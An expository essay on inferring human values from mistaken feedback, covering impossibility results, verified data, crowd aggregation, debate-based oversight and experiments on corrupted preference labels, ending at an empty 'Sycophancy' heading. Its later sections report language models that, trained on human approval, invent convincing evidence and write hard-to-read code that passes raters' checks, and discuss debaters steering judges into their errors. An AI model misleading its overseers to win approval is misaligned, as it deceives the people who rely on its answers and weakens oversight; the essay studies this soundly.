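People regularly distinguish one another's errors from their values, even though the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. We recognise a friend's slip of the tongue or a stranger's wrong turn, and other people usually agree with us. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they didn't learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. On this view, a learner could also separate errors from values if it were built with the same assumptions.

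It is less clear how many assumptions a learner needs. In the discussion below Armstrong's essay, one reader argues that a few obvious ones would be enough. The reader had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich. An anti-rational planner would imply that they had wanted to stab themselves, so the reader argues that this one observation rules it out. Armstrong replies that any particular reward function is easy to rule out, but that a vast number remain, many of them simpler than the right one, and that ruling them all out would amount to writing the right one by hand. The reader answers that each test removes a large share of the harmful candidates, and the two don't reach agreement.

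We can rule out the anti-rational planner in the kitchen example only because we already assume that the person doesn't want to be stabbed. That assumption is about as safe as any, but it is about values. A learner might make a riskier assumption, such as that people's actions serve their values better than random actions would. Another participant in the discussion raises the possibility that human activity is making some terrible future more likely. The learner would then have to infer that people want that future.

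One could also object that the theorem is too pessimistic to guide practice, since its proof uses a planner that ignores what the person wants. This is fair for the indifferent and anti-greedy pairs, but the result still matters in practice when two ordinary explanations disagree. If we assume that the overseer's judgments are better than chance by the overseer's own values, we can discard three of the five pairs in the table. The indifferent overseer has no better answers to pick, the anti-greedy one is always wrong, and the one who wants inaccurate answers gets them only 10% of the time. Worlds A and B both remain, with overseers who are right 90% and 100% of the time, so the assumption doesn't help us choose between them. Neither world requires a strange planner, since people do trust confident prose and some people do like it.

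### Learning the biases from behaviour

If designers don't know the overseer's planner, a learner might be able to infer it along with the reward. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. In their example, a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. A learner that assumes only random errors can't tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish even later. A learner with the wrong theory of bias can do worse. If it assumes that the student overvalues short-term pleasures, it may infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

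Shah and colleagues start from the impossibility result and add assumptions until they no longer know of an argument that makes the task hopeless. They first assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough, because someone who always maximises a reward behaves exactly like someone who always minimises its negative, in every environment. They then add one of two further assumptions:

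- the person is close to optimal, so the learner starts from a rational planner and departs from it only as far as the behaviour requires;
- the designer knows the person's reward in some tasks, so the learner can infer the planner from those tasks and use it to infer rewards in the rest.

They tested both on simulated people moving around a grid with good and bad squares, where any move could slip sideways. Some of these people were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations or took long detours to avoid them, and others were over- or underconfident about where a move would take them. The learner modelled the planner with a neural network structured like a standard planning algorithm.

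Learning the planner led to better inferences about rewards than assuming the wrong bias did. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this inaccuracy outweighed the gain, even when the learner had access to some known rewards. Shah and colleagues recommend a middle course between learning everything and using what we know about human biases. The network's inaccuracy was their main obstacle, and better architectures might remove it. The method would still need its assumptions, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the first one is strong, since people may well have different biases in different kinds of task.

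In the running example, assuming that the overseer is near-optimal is a poor way to infer the overseer's values. This assumption favours the explanation with the fewest errors, and in world B the overseer makes none. A learner that models the overseer as a rational planner unless the record contradicts this will therefore conclude that the overseer values confidence.

Starting from questions where the overseer's values are known is more promising. Suppose the designer knows that the overseer wants accuracy on medical questions, and the overseer picks confident errors there too. The learner can infer that a confident tone overrides this overseer's values. But if tone always decides the choice, the overseer would make the same picks on other disputed prompts whatever they valued, so those picks contain no information about values. The learner may therefore infer correctly how the overseer chooses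 and still not know what the overseer wants. To find out, it needs other comparisons, such as pairs of equally confident answers, or a reason to think that the overseer wants the same thing everywhere.

Other biases make values easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person near a hole can go for either of two rewards, one worth 1 and the other worth 4. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour gives no information about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. A learner that knows about the optimism can then infer which reward the person prefers.

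### The same dispute in welfare economics

Economists traditionally infer what is good for people from what they choose, assuming that they choose rationally. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, argue that even rational choices wouldn't reveal well-being, because well-being may also depend on the options a person didn't take. Someone who keeps candy within reach may not find it tempting, or may be happier without it but never remove it because that would mean admitting weakness. Their behaviour is the same in both cases. In general, any behaviour is consistent with any claim about which circumstances make people better off. This resembles Theorem 1, except that here the reward is undetermined even though the planner is perfectly rational.

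The remedy Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) propose in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* is to make a modest assumption about preferences in a simple setting, infer people's mistakes there, and use those mistakes to interpret choices elsewhere. Suppose, for example, that a fair coin has landed heads six times in a row. A correct bet on heads wins a dollar with probability 0.55, and a correct bet on tails wins a dollar with probability 0.45. If a dollar is worth the same to people however the coin lands, a person who bets on tails must think tails is more likely. Their bet reveals the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is "due".

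Now suppose the same person prefers a bet that gives blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads to the reverse bet, but switches after six tails. If we assume they commit the gambler's fallacy, we can infer that they like blueberries more. The bets fit equally well with a rival theory that they make no mistake and simply enjoy betting on a change, but under that theory we can't infer anything from their choice of berries. Kőszegi and Rabin prefer the first theory because it is more plausible and applies in more settings. Like Shah and colleagues' use of tasks with known rewards, the inference depends on something that the choices don't show.

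People can agree that someone mispredicted her own behaviour and still disagree about what she wanted, because the source of the mistake can be unclear. For example, a pregnant woman predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetics, and would choose to do so now, but asks for them during labour. She may have underestimated the pain, in which case her later choice is the better guide to her interests, or she may have had a settled wish and lost her self-control, in which case her earlier choice is.

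Bernheim and Rangel cite Kőszegi and Rabin on the limits of choice data, but they define what is better for a person by the person's choices rather than by a hidden objective. They count x as better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available. When choices conflict, the criterion doesn't rank the options, and Bernheim and Rangel accept this ambiguity. In the running example, the criterion favours the confident answer on every disputed prompt, because the overseer never picks the hedged one.

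Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to set aside suspect choices if evidence other than the choices themselves indicates that the person misunderstood the options. A simple test showing that the person overlooked critical information can be enough to make a choice suspect. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although the traffic comes from the right, and nobody infers that they wanted to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice made under suspect conditions that conflicts with choices made under better ones.

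An analyst must also separate the options from the conditions under which the overseer chooses, which raises the original problem again. If a confident tone is part of what the overseer is choosing, like the colour of a car, then picking it expresses a preference. If it is only a manner of presentation, it may distort a choice between two claims. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether the feature would stay the same if someone else made the choice. An answer's tone stays the same whoever picks it, so this test arguably favours world B, but they accept that other analysts may draw the line elsewhere.

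The two approaches would treat a known error differently. Suppose a test shows that the overseer wrongly believed the confident answers on disputed prompts were correct. Bernheim and Rangel would discard those judgments, which leaves no guidance on those prompts unless the overseer has also compared the same answers while knowing the facts. Kőszegi and Rabin would use the false belief to reinterpret the judgments and infer what the overseer wanted. Bernheim and Rangel agree that this is possible in principle, but suspect that economists, neuroscientists and psychologists don't yet understand people's thinking well enough to do it in most cases.

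## Outside information that makes the objective learnable again

A learner that can't tell two worlds apart needs evidence that differs between them. A designer might get such evidence from a few judgments known to be correct, from other overseers, from events in the world, or from the same overseer working under better conditions. Sometimes very little is needed, and one well-chosen comparison can settle the running example. But each of these sources depends on an assumption that the ordinary feedback can't confirm.

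### A small set of verified judgments

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) introduced the *semi-verified model*. The learner receives a large dataset in which an unknown share α = 1 − η is genuine and the rest can be anything. It also receives k verified data points, which are known to come from the same distribution as the genuine ones. For example, if half the dataset is fake and this leaves two candidate answers, the learner can use a little verified data to tell which is right.

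The large set narrows the candidates through list-decodable learning, and the small set picks one of them. Suppose there are m candidates, one of which is the intended objective, and every other candidate disagrees with it on at least a share τ of prompts. A verified comparison on a random prompt rules out any given wrong candidate with probability at least τ. After k comparisons, the chance that some wrong candidate survives is at most

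(m − 1)(1 − τ)^k.

In the running example m is 2 and τ is 10%, so 29 random comparisons reduce the chance of missing every disputed prompt to 4.7%. With a thousand candidates, 94 comparisons give similar confidence, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of m. A designer who knows both candidates can do better by finding a prompt on which they disagree and verifying that one comparison. As with the flagging oracle, someone still has to judge it correctly.

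These numbers hold only if the list contains the intended objective. Charikar and colleagues point out that untrusted data can't reduce the need for verified data unless we assume something about the untrusted data, and they assume that a share α of it is genuine. They also show that if k verified points would be enough, a learner without any can draw sets of k points from the untrusted data and treat each set as verified. With α = ¼ and k = 3, one set in 64 is entirely genuine on average, so a few hundred sets almost certainly include a good one. Each verified point therefore shortens the learner's list by a factor of about 1/α.

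In some problems, a single random verified point is enough to get an approximate answer, with an error bound that grows as 1/√α, where α is the genuine share of the data. But Charikar and colleagues warn that their general bound guarantees almost nothing for linear classification. Fitting a linear reward model to comparisons is a linear classification problem, so the bound may be of little use for preference feedback.

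High accuracy takes more verified data. For the bell curves that Chen and colleagues studied, a learner needs on the order of ln(L)/ε² trusted points, where L is the length of the list and ε is the permitted error. With their formula for L, this is ln²(1/α)/ε⁴, regardless of the number of dimensions. A learner using only trusted points needs on the order of d/ε² of them in d dimensions. If we ignore constants, then for α = ¼ and ε = 0.1, the untrusted data reduce the number of trusted points needed only above about 190 dimensions. A better method might lower that threshold, since the best possible rates are still unknown.

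### When reliable overseers are a minority

If each overseer judges several prompts, their judgments show which answers go together. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, use this to recover the answers to n yes-or-no items from a crowd where very few reviewers are reliable. Each reviewer assesses r random items. A share α of the reviewers err on each item independently with probability p, and the rest may write anything. With enough reviewers and a fixed number of verified items, a learner can get nearly all n items right if

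α > 1/(2 − 2p)^r.

The table gives the share of reliable reviewers that the crowd must exceed.

| Items per reviewer | Reliable reviewers never err | They err on 10% of items | They err on 30% of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56% | 71% |
| 2 | 25% | 31% | 51% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 5.3% | 19% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.28% | 3.5% |

The condition follows from counting.

1. There are 2^r possible ways to answer r items, so an average answer pattern comes from a share 1/2^r of the reviewers who assessed those items.
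2. Reliable reviewers alone submit the fully correct pattern with a share of at least α(1 − p)^r. Under the condition, this is more than 1/2^r.
3. The learner discards every pattern with a share of 1/2^r or less. The correct pattern survives, and the learner always discards at least one other, because the patterns can't all be above average.
4. Doing this for every group of r items leaves only a limited number of substantially different ways to answer all n items. The verified items pick among these.

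Suppose 30% of overseers want accuracy and recognise it, while 70% fall for a confident tone, and each overseer judges two prompts. When the two groups disagree on both prompts, 30% of overseers pick both hedged answers, 70% pick both confident answers, and nobody picks one of each. A majority vote would be wrong on every disputed prompt. From the pattern of choices, however, the learner can infer that either the hedged answer is right on all disputed prompts or the confident answer is. Verifying the answer to one disputed prompt then shows which is right on all the others, and nobody has to give the learner the two candidate objectives in advance.

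The threshold can't be improved. At or below it, the unreliable reviewers can make every pattern equally common, which leaves no information in the dataset. Above it, a modest number of verified items is enough. For r = 2, 5% errors and 95% confidence, Meister and Valiant's formula gives about 180, ignoring constants, whether there are a thousand items or a million. That figure is for a slow method, and their fast algorithm needs far more. The main obstacle is the number of reviewers, which is on the order of n^r. For a thousand items, that means a million reviewers at r = 2 and 10³⁰ at r = 10. Nobody will collect that much data, so the result for ten items per reviewer describes only what such data could contain.

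A learner needs far fewer judgments if it can choose which items to verify and send the same item to many workers. Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, prove this for a crowd in which most workers may be malicious, if the reliable workers, a fraction α of the crowd, err on any item with probability below α/16. The number of verified items depends on α but not on the size of the problem, and the total number of labels is a constant multiple of the number needed with perfect workers.

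Suppose 80% of the workers are malicious and the reliable 20% err at most 1% of the time. Then at most 80.2% of workers, all the malicious ones and 1% of the rest, can agree on a wrong answer. If a larger majority agrees on an answer, the learner accepts it. Otherwise it verifies the item and excludes everyone who got it wrong. That removes at least 19.8% of the crowd, and hardly any of those workers are reliable. Malicious workers therefore risk exclusion when they give wrong answers.

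Both methods fail if every overseer makes the same mistake. In world A of the running example, the reliable share on disputed prompts is zero. Meister and Valiant's learner would discard the correct patterns because nobody submitted them. Zeng and Shen's learner would accept the confident answer without verifying it because the crowd is unanimous. The 29 random comparisons avoid this weakness because the designer selects them regardless of how much the overseers agree. Verifying only the prompts on which overseers disagree saves money but misses errors they all share.

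### What agreement between overseers reveals

When several overseers judge the same prompts, we can infer their error rates without knowing any of the right answers. Suppose three overseers have error rates e₁, e₂ and e₃, which don't depend on which answer is right. Suppose also that their errors are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once we know the right answer, learning that one overseer made a mistake doesn't change the probability that another did.

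1. The first two overseers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂.
2. Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂). The other two pairs give similar products.
3. Multiplying the two products that involve the first overseer, and dividing by the third product, leaves (1 − 2e₁)².

If the first overseer agrees with the second on 74% of prompts and with the third on 66%, and those two agree with each other on 62%, the products (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂), (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₃) and (1 − 2e₂)(1 − 2e₃) are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then (1 − 2e₁)² is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so the three overseers' error rates are either 10%, 20% and 30%, or 90%, 80% and 70%.

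Two overseers aren't enough to determine their error rates. If they agree on 74% of prompts, their error rates could be 10% and 20%, or zero and 26%. Three overseers are typically enough, even when their error rates depend on which answer is right. Their labels on a prompt can form eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. This matches the number of unknowns: two error rates for each overseer, and the share of prompts on which the first answer is right. Three overseers aren't enough in some special cases, for example if one of them guesses at random.

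Adding overseers cannot resolve the remaining choice between 10% and 90%, because swapping every label leaves all the agreement rates unchanged. Either verified data or the assumption that most overseers are better than chance resolves it. Meister and Valiant give an example in which the reviews show that all items have the same value but not what that value is, and verifying one item reveals it. Likewise, one verified comparison on any prompt is enough to detect a swapped pair of buttons in the labelling interface.

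Shared errors are harder to deal with because they produce agreement. Suppose three overseers in world A pick the more confident answer except for random slips on 10% of prompts. Any two of them agree 82% of the time, so the formula gives an error rate of 10%. Judged by accuracy, their error rate is 18%, because they are wrong nine times out of ten on disputed prompts. Overseers in world B with the same slips would produce the same record, but their error rate would actually be 10%. The formula measures how often each overseer departs from the rule they share, whether or not that rule is the intended one. Extra overseers, like readings from more than 2q states, help only if they don't all fail together.

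Language models that act as judges often fail together. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found error correlations on one benchmark of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries of Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 within juries of MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.95, averaging any number of votes reduces random error no more than about 1.05 independent judges would. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge juries was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one judge was confidently wrong on 83 items, and the median verdict of three language models repeated the wrong answer on 82 of them.

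As *SLMJury* points out, choosing judges whose errors differ requires knowing which items each judge gets wrong, and nobody has this information when the judges are in use. So the independence assumption also needs verified data to support it.

### Outcomes checked against the world

A designer can check some judgments against outside evidence, for example by running a program to see whether it crashes or by looking up a claim in a reference work. On a disputed prompt, such a check shows that the hedged answer is correct.

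That is true in both worlds, so the check alone gives no evidence about which one is real. If the designer stipulated that the intended objective is accuracy, one check would show which answer to prefer on that prompt, but the stipulation would already have settled the question of values.

Alternatively, the designer could show the result to the overseer and ask for a new comparison. An overseer who wanted accuracy would now pick the hedged answer, while one who wanted confidence would not. This distinguishes the two worlds with one informed comparison, but it assumes that the informed judgment is the one that counts and that the overseer doesn't switch merely to look like a careful rater.

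A check can also be right about the outcome and still miss part of what someone wanted. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines solutions to science problems that reach the correct answer by a shortcut. For example, a solver may find a number by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, when the problem was meant to test mathematical analysis. Every step is valid, so checking the steps for errors doesn't catch the shortcut either. When used to find shortcuts, a tool for detecting wrong steps was right in only about 42% of the cases it flagged. The models that audited the solutions didn't fully agree on what counted as a shortcut. On the same 300 solutions, Gemini and Claude each flagged about 26%, and GPT-5.2 flagged 46%. Whether bisection is a mistake depends on what the person who set the problem wanted, which the correct answer doesn't show.

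Some questions cannot be checked safely. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that repeated testing corrects errors of judgment in fields such as physics. Experiments by Michelson and Morley in 1887, for example, helped end the belief that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether. The essay is mainly about whether an advanced AI system is safe, and the decisive test would be to deploy it where it could do serious harm. By then it may be too late to correct a mistake. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, but people may be systematically wrong about how much those tests reveal.

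### Debate and other help for the overseer

When the correct answer can't be observed directly, a designer can try to improve the judgment itself. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Designers hope each debater will expose the other's errors. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) adds that the judge must recognise those errors once they are exposed.

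Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. They balanced the human judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%) under consultancy, a comparison condition in which a single AI system argued for one answer and the judge could question it. When groups voted after the debate, with votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

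The same debates helped AI judges less. When the instructions to Claude Sonnet 4 included a false belief about the topic, debate lowered its accuracy from 13% to 8%. When they included a true belief, debate raised its accuracy from 91% to 93%. The overall change was not significant, but a judge that moves towards its starting belief isn't correcting a systematic error. Some other models partly recovered from false beliefs, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy rose from 4% to 20%.

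Carro and colleagues could describe the human judges' changes of mind as corrections because they had written the questions and knew the answers. A designer without an answer key sees only that people changed their minds after hearing arguments, which also happens when people are misled. Someone must decide that judgments made after a debate count as corrected.

Giving people more time and information isn't a safe rule either. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people answers from an AI system that they knew was usually but not always right. After researching the questions online, participants became more confident in the system's answers, even the wrong ones. In another experiment, reading arguments for both answers improved accuracy where the system was wrong, but not overall. If a designer had treated the researched judgments as corrected, some errors would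 have become harder to remove.

Theorists have tried to design protocols that tolerate a judge's systematic errors. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) assumes that people answer at most a share ε of questions wrongly, and that it is unknown which ones. One debater, Alice, defends a claim and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob may replace people's answers with his own on any share ε of questions. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice wins exactly when her argument survives every such replacement.

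The share of questions people get wrong depends on which questions we count. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, while debaters trained to win steer nearly every question into that 1%. Wei Dai, in a comment on the proposal, also worried that tolerating errors could let Bob replace every answer relevant to a particular claim, since those may be a tiny share of all questions. In the running example, ε would have to be 10%, which lets Bob overrule the overseer on every disputed prompt. The protocol would then protect against the overseer's mistakes on those prompts, but it couldn't use the prompts to learn what the overseer wants.

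A protocol also can't correct every error in the human judgments it relies on. Irving describes debate as a quick way to evaluate a much larger process, in which people would examine every branch of an argument. If people are systematically biased, the full process may reach the wrong conclusion, and a debate that reproduced it perfectly would reach the same one.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives guarantees for checking an AI system's claims, based on explicit assumptions about the person. The designer must supply two numbers: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these are 10% and 5%, a false claim survives one round at most 15% of the time, and three independent rounds less than 0.4% of the time. But if the person makes the same mistake in every round, repeating the check can't reduce the risk below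 5%.

### Who verifies the verified data

Sceptics can object that outside information only moves the problem. Suppose an expert judges a disputed prompt and picks the hedged answer. The designer concludes that the overseer was mistaken. But an expert who valued confidence would have picked the other answer, and the designer would then have "verified" world B. The expert is another person whose values and errors we can't separate by observation, and checking the expert would require yet another trusted judgment. Calling data verified is therefore a normative assumption, like those Armstrong and Mindermann found necessary for telling errors from values.

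In Meister and Valiant's main application, a company has a survey of all its customers and wants to know what students like. It hires a few students to rate some products and uses their ratings as the verified data. "Reliable" here means "student", and none of the other customers made a mistake. If the company had hired pensioners instead, the same survey could have led it to a different answer.

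The same difficulty arises for Irving's ε. Dai asked how an experiment could establish how often people are wrong when many of the questions that matter have no known answers to compare with. The reply was that larger teams of experts with more time can sometimes give more accurate answers, which provides some evidence about ε. Otherwise, developers might raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. In the reply's words, this "isn't amazing", and it sets ε near the highest value that still allows useful progress, which may not be safe.

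The best response to the sceptic is to accept that some assumption is necessary and make it small enough to examine. Standard preference training assumes that every judgment in a large record expresses what the overseer wants. A designer who verifies one disputed prompt assumes only that the hedged answer is better on that prompt. Other people can check this by reading the prompt and looking up the facts, without a theory of human bias or a general definition of error. This seems to be an improvement, even though the impossibility theorem still holds.

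One comparison is enough in the running example only because its two candidates differ on a tenth of the prompts. If they differed on one prompt in a thousand, separating them would take about 3,000 random comparisons, and people would have to examine all of them. The method also assumes that the list of candidates includes the true objective. Suppose the overseer wants accuracy in medical answers and confidence elsewhere. If the list omits that mixed objective, a verified medical prompt will lead the learner to conclude that the overseer wants accuracy everywhere.

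Our trust in the verification also limits how sure we can be of the result. Suppose a designer initially considers both worlds equally likely. The designer is 90% sure that the expert shares the intended objective, and gives the remaining 10% to the expert holding the opposite one. If the expert picks the hedged answer, the probability of world A rises to 90%. A hundred more answers from the same expert would leave it at 90%, because the remaining doubt is about the expert's values.

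## What trained models do with mistaken feedback

A designer who relies on verified judgments has to trust whoever verified them, but an experimenter can choose a task with known answers, corrupt the feedback, and check which objective a model learns. The impossibility theorems imply that feedback can't show which of two indistinguishable worlds is real, but they don't predict the result of such an experiment. A trained model still answers every disputed prompt, so it behaves as if one of the two worlds were real.

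### Scattered errors

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) assume that mistakes are rare exceptions to a consistent pattern. Their method, R³M, fits a reward model and a separate correction for each comparison. It models the log-odds of the recorded preference as the difference in reward plus the correction, and adds a penalty of λ to the training loss for each unit of correction.

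This limits how strongly one comparison can affect the reward model. In standard training, a label to which the model assigns a 5% probability pulls on the rewards with strength 0.95. With λ = 0.1, the correction accounts for most of the disagreement and the pull is only 0.1. Bukharin and colleagues prove that for n comparisons, s of them corrupted, the squared error in the learned rewards is at most proportional to 4s/n plus a term that vanishes as n grows. The bound therefore vanishes if s grows more slowly than n, but if 10% of the comparisons are always corrupted, 4s/n stays at 0.4.

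Experiments on three simulated robots compared R³M with standard training, using labels based on the simulator's true reward. Some simulated overseers erred mostly on close comparisons, some gave too much weight to the end of each clip, and some reversed the clearest comparisons. R³M beat standard training in almost every setting. With errors on close comparisons, for example, it raised one robot's return from 67% to 85% of what training on the true reward achieved. But when overseers reversed the clearest quarter of comparisons, neither method got any robot above 26% of the return from training on the true reward.

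They also trained Llama-2 7B on human preferences about dialogue and summaries. R³M beat the starting model in 64% of dialogue comparisons and 62% of summary comparisons, while standard preference optimization beat it in 60% and 58%. Another language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, judged these comparisons, and there were no independent correct answers to check its judgments against.

None of this tests whether a model copies a consistent error. The overseer who overweights the end of a clip follows a rule, but the reward model can't represent that rule exactly, because it scores one moment at a time and ignores where that moment falls in the clip. In the running example, "prefer the confident answer" fits every judgment, while "prefer the accurate answer" needs a correction on a tenth of them, and each correction incurs a penalty. R³M would therefore favour confidence, even in world A.

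### How much corruption models withstand

More recent experiments measure how performance falls as the share of corrupted labels rises. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, flipped up to half of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences from Anthropic, and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Flipping 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the smaller model's scores for preferred and rejected answers, while halving the larger model's gap took 33%. Accuracy changed much less, falling by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were flipped.

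This matches the theory that random label flips shrink the gaps between answers without changing their order. If people prefer one answer 95% of the time and 16% of labels flip, the recorded preference is about 80%. The log-odds fall by about half, but the preferred answer still ranks higher.

Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. When half of the labels were flipped, a reward model trained on the original labels scored the picks no higher than randomly chosen answers. The corrupted model's own scores still rose as it had more answers to choose from, so a designer who looked only at those scores would have thought the answers were improving.

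Two other papers also show gradual decline. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half of the training labels with random ones lowered a reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard test, from 0.843 to 0.757. Replacing all of them lowered it to 0.532, close to chance. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, was trained with the highest share of flipped labels tested, it won 34.5% of comparisons against a version trained on clean labels.

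Identifying flipped labels is harder than training a model well despite them. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates the probability that each label is wrong. When 20% of labels were deliberately flipped, the method gave a flipped label a higher probability than an unflipped one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On data without added flips, a separate reward model disagreed with 23% of the labels, but this doesn't show whether the labels or the reward model were wrong.

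The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu flipped the 30% of comparisons with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model's preferences reversed on 40% of pairs, almost as many as after flipping half of all labels at random. Flipping the 30% with the largest gaps reversed 23%. Bukharin and colleagues, however, found severe damage from errors on the clearest comparisons, so the most harmful kind of error may depend on the task.

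### Errors a model can copy

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested imitation by using a small language model as the overseer. They trained the small model on correct answers, used it to label new questions, and trained a larger model on those labels. They also trained the larger model on correct answers to set a ceiling. Their main measure is how much of the performance gap between the small model and this ceiling the larger model closes when trained on the small model's labels.

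In an image-recognition test, the overseer was right 56.6% of the time. A student trained on the overseer's labels was right 64.2% of the time, and the same student trained on correct labels was right 74.9% of the time. The student trained on the overseer's labels therefore recovered 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap between the overseer and the student trained on correct labels, or about 42%. On 22 language tasks, the largest models from the GPT-4 family often recovered more than half of the gap. On the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10%.

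The students did copy some of their overseers' errors. In many cases, a student agreed with its overseer more often than the overseer was right. If an overseer is right 70% of the time and a student agrees with it 80% of the time, the student must repeat the overseer's errors on at least 10% of questions. When the student was much larger than its overseer, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap on the ChatGPT data and 15 on the language tasks, but knowing when to stop requires the correct answers.

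Burns and colleagues then varied the kind of error, in most tests without changing how accurate the labels were.

| Errors in the labels | What the student learned |
|---|---|
| Random flips | Answers much more accurate than the labels |
| Errors of a simpler model that the student could reproduce exactly | Answers little better than the labels |
| Errors of that simpler model, plus random flips | Roughly the simpler model's answers, without the flips |
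| Flips on the longest prompts | The errors themselves, sooner than with a real small model's labels |

The third row shows most clearly that training removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones. The added flips made the labels less accurate than the simpler model, but the student still came close to that model's accuracy.

The most extreme test added the overseer's opinion to each question, so the student could match every label by repeating that opinion. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. An extra training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers had recovered about 80% of the gap on the original tasks, but it recovered less than 5% in this test.

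Burns and colleagues acknowledge that with unlimited data, simply fitting the labels should lead to perfect imitation and no gain. The student's advantage therefore depends on how training stops short of a perfect fit. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual explanations, which are that the student has more capacity, uses stronger regularisation (a penalty on complicated solutions), or stops early. It also studies a case where teacher and student choose from the same set of linear models and the student trains to convergence. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) describes results of the form

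student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε),

where misfit measures how far the student departs from the teacher's labels and ε is a residual. A student that reproduces the labels has no misfit, and so no guaranteed gain.

So a supervisor's accuracy alone is a poor guide to what a student will learn. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proves a version of this for students that can absorb only part of their supervisors' errors. It shows that the best supervisor depends on which errors the student absorbs, and that weighting supervisors by their errors alone can be arbitrarily worse, in relative terms, than the best weighting.

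### Training on human approval

Burns and colleagues used models as overseers, while *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured people's errors in judging models' outputs before and after the models' training. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. People judged outputs on 250 questions for each task. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and ten students had ten minutes for each program.

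For the stories, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and one on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, which roughly matched how people checked the code. Training raised approval in all three settings but barely changed correctness.

| Setting | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
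|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the models got wrong both before and after training. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the raters' own tests. This looks like the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues predicted. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, it improved and the models misled people far less.

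However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original study's code. Training cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't receive the stories, so they could judge only how an argument sounded. In the programming task, training also truncated about a third of the prompts.

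Chandna and colleagues repeated the story task with the general reward model. They restored the full stories, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and let the model reason before answering. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the study with human raters or test the other two settings, and they accept that training on human feedback can create incentives to mislead.

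The original error rates are still valid measurements of those raters' behavior, but they are weak evidence about ordinary training. Without the story, a reward model can't distinguish persuasive correct answers from persuasive wrong ones, so its feedback does little to train the model to be correct. Restoring the story gave the reward model evidence that distinguishes them.

### Sycophancy and the preferences behind it

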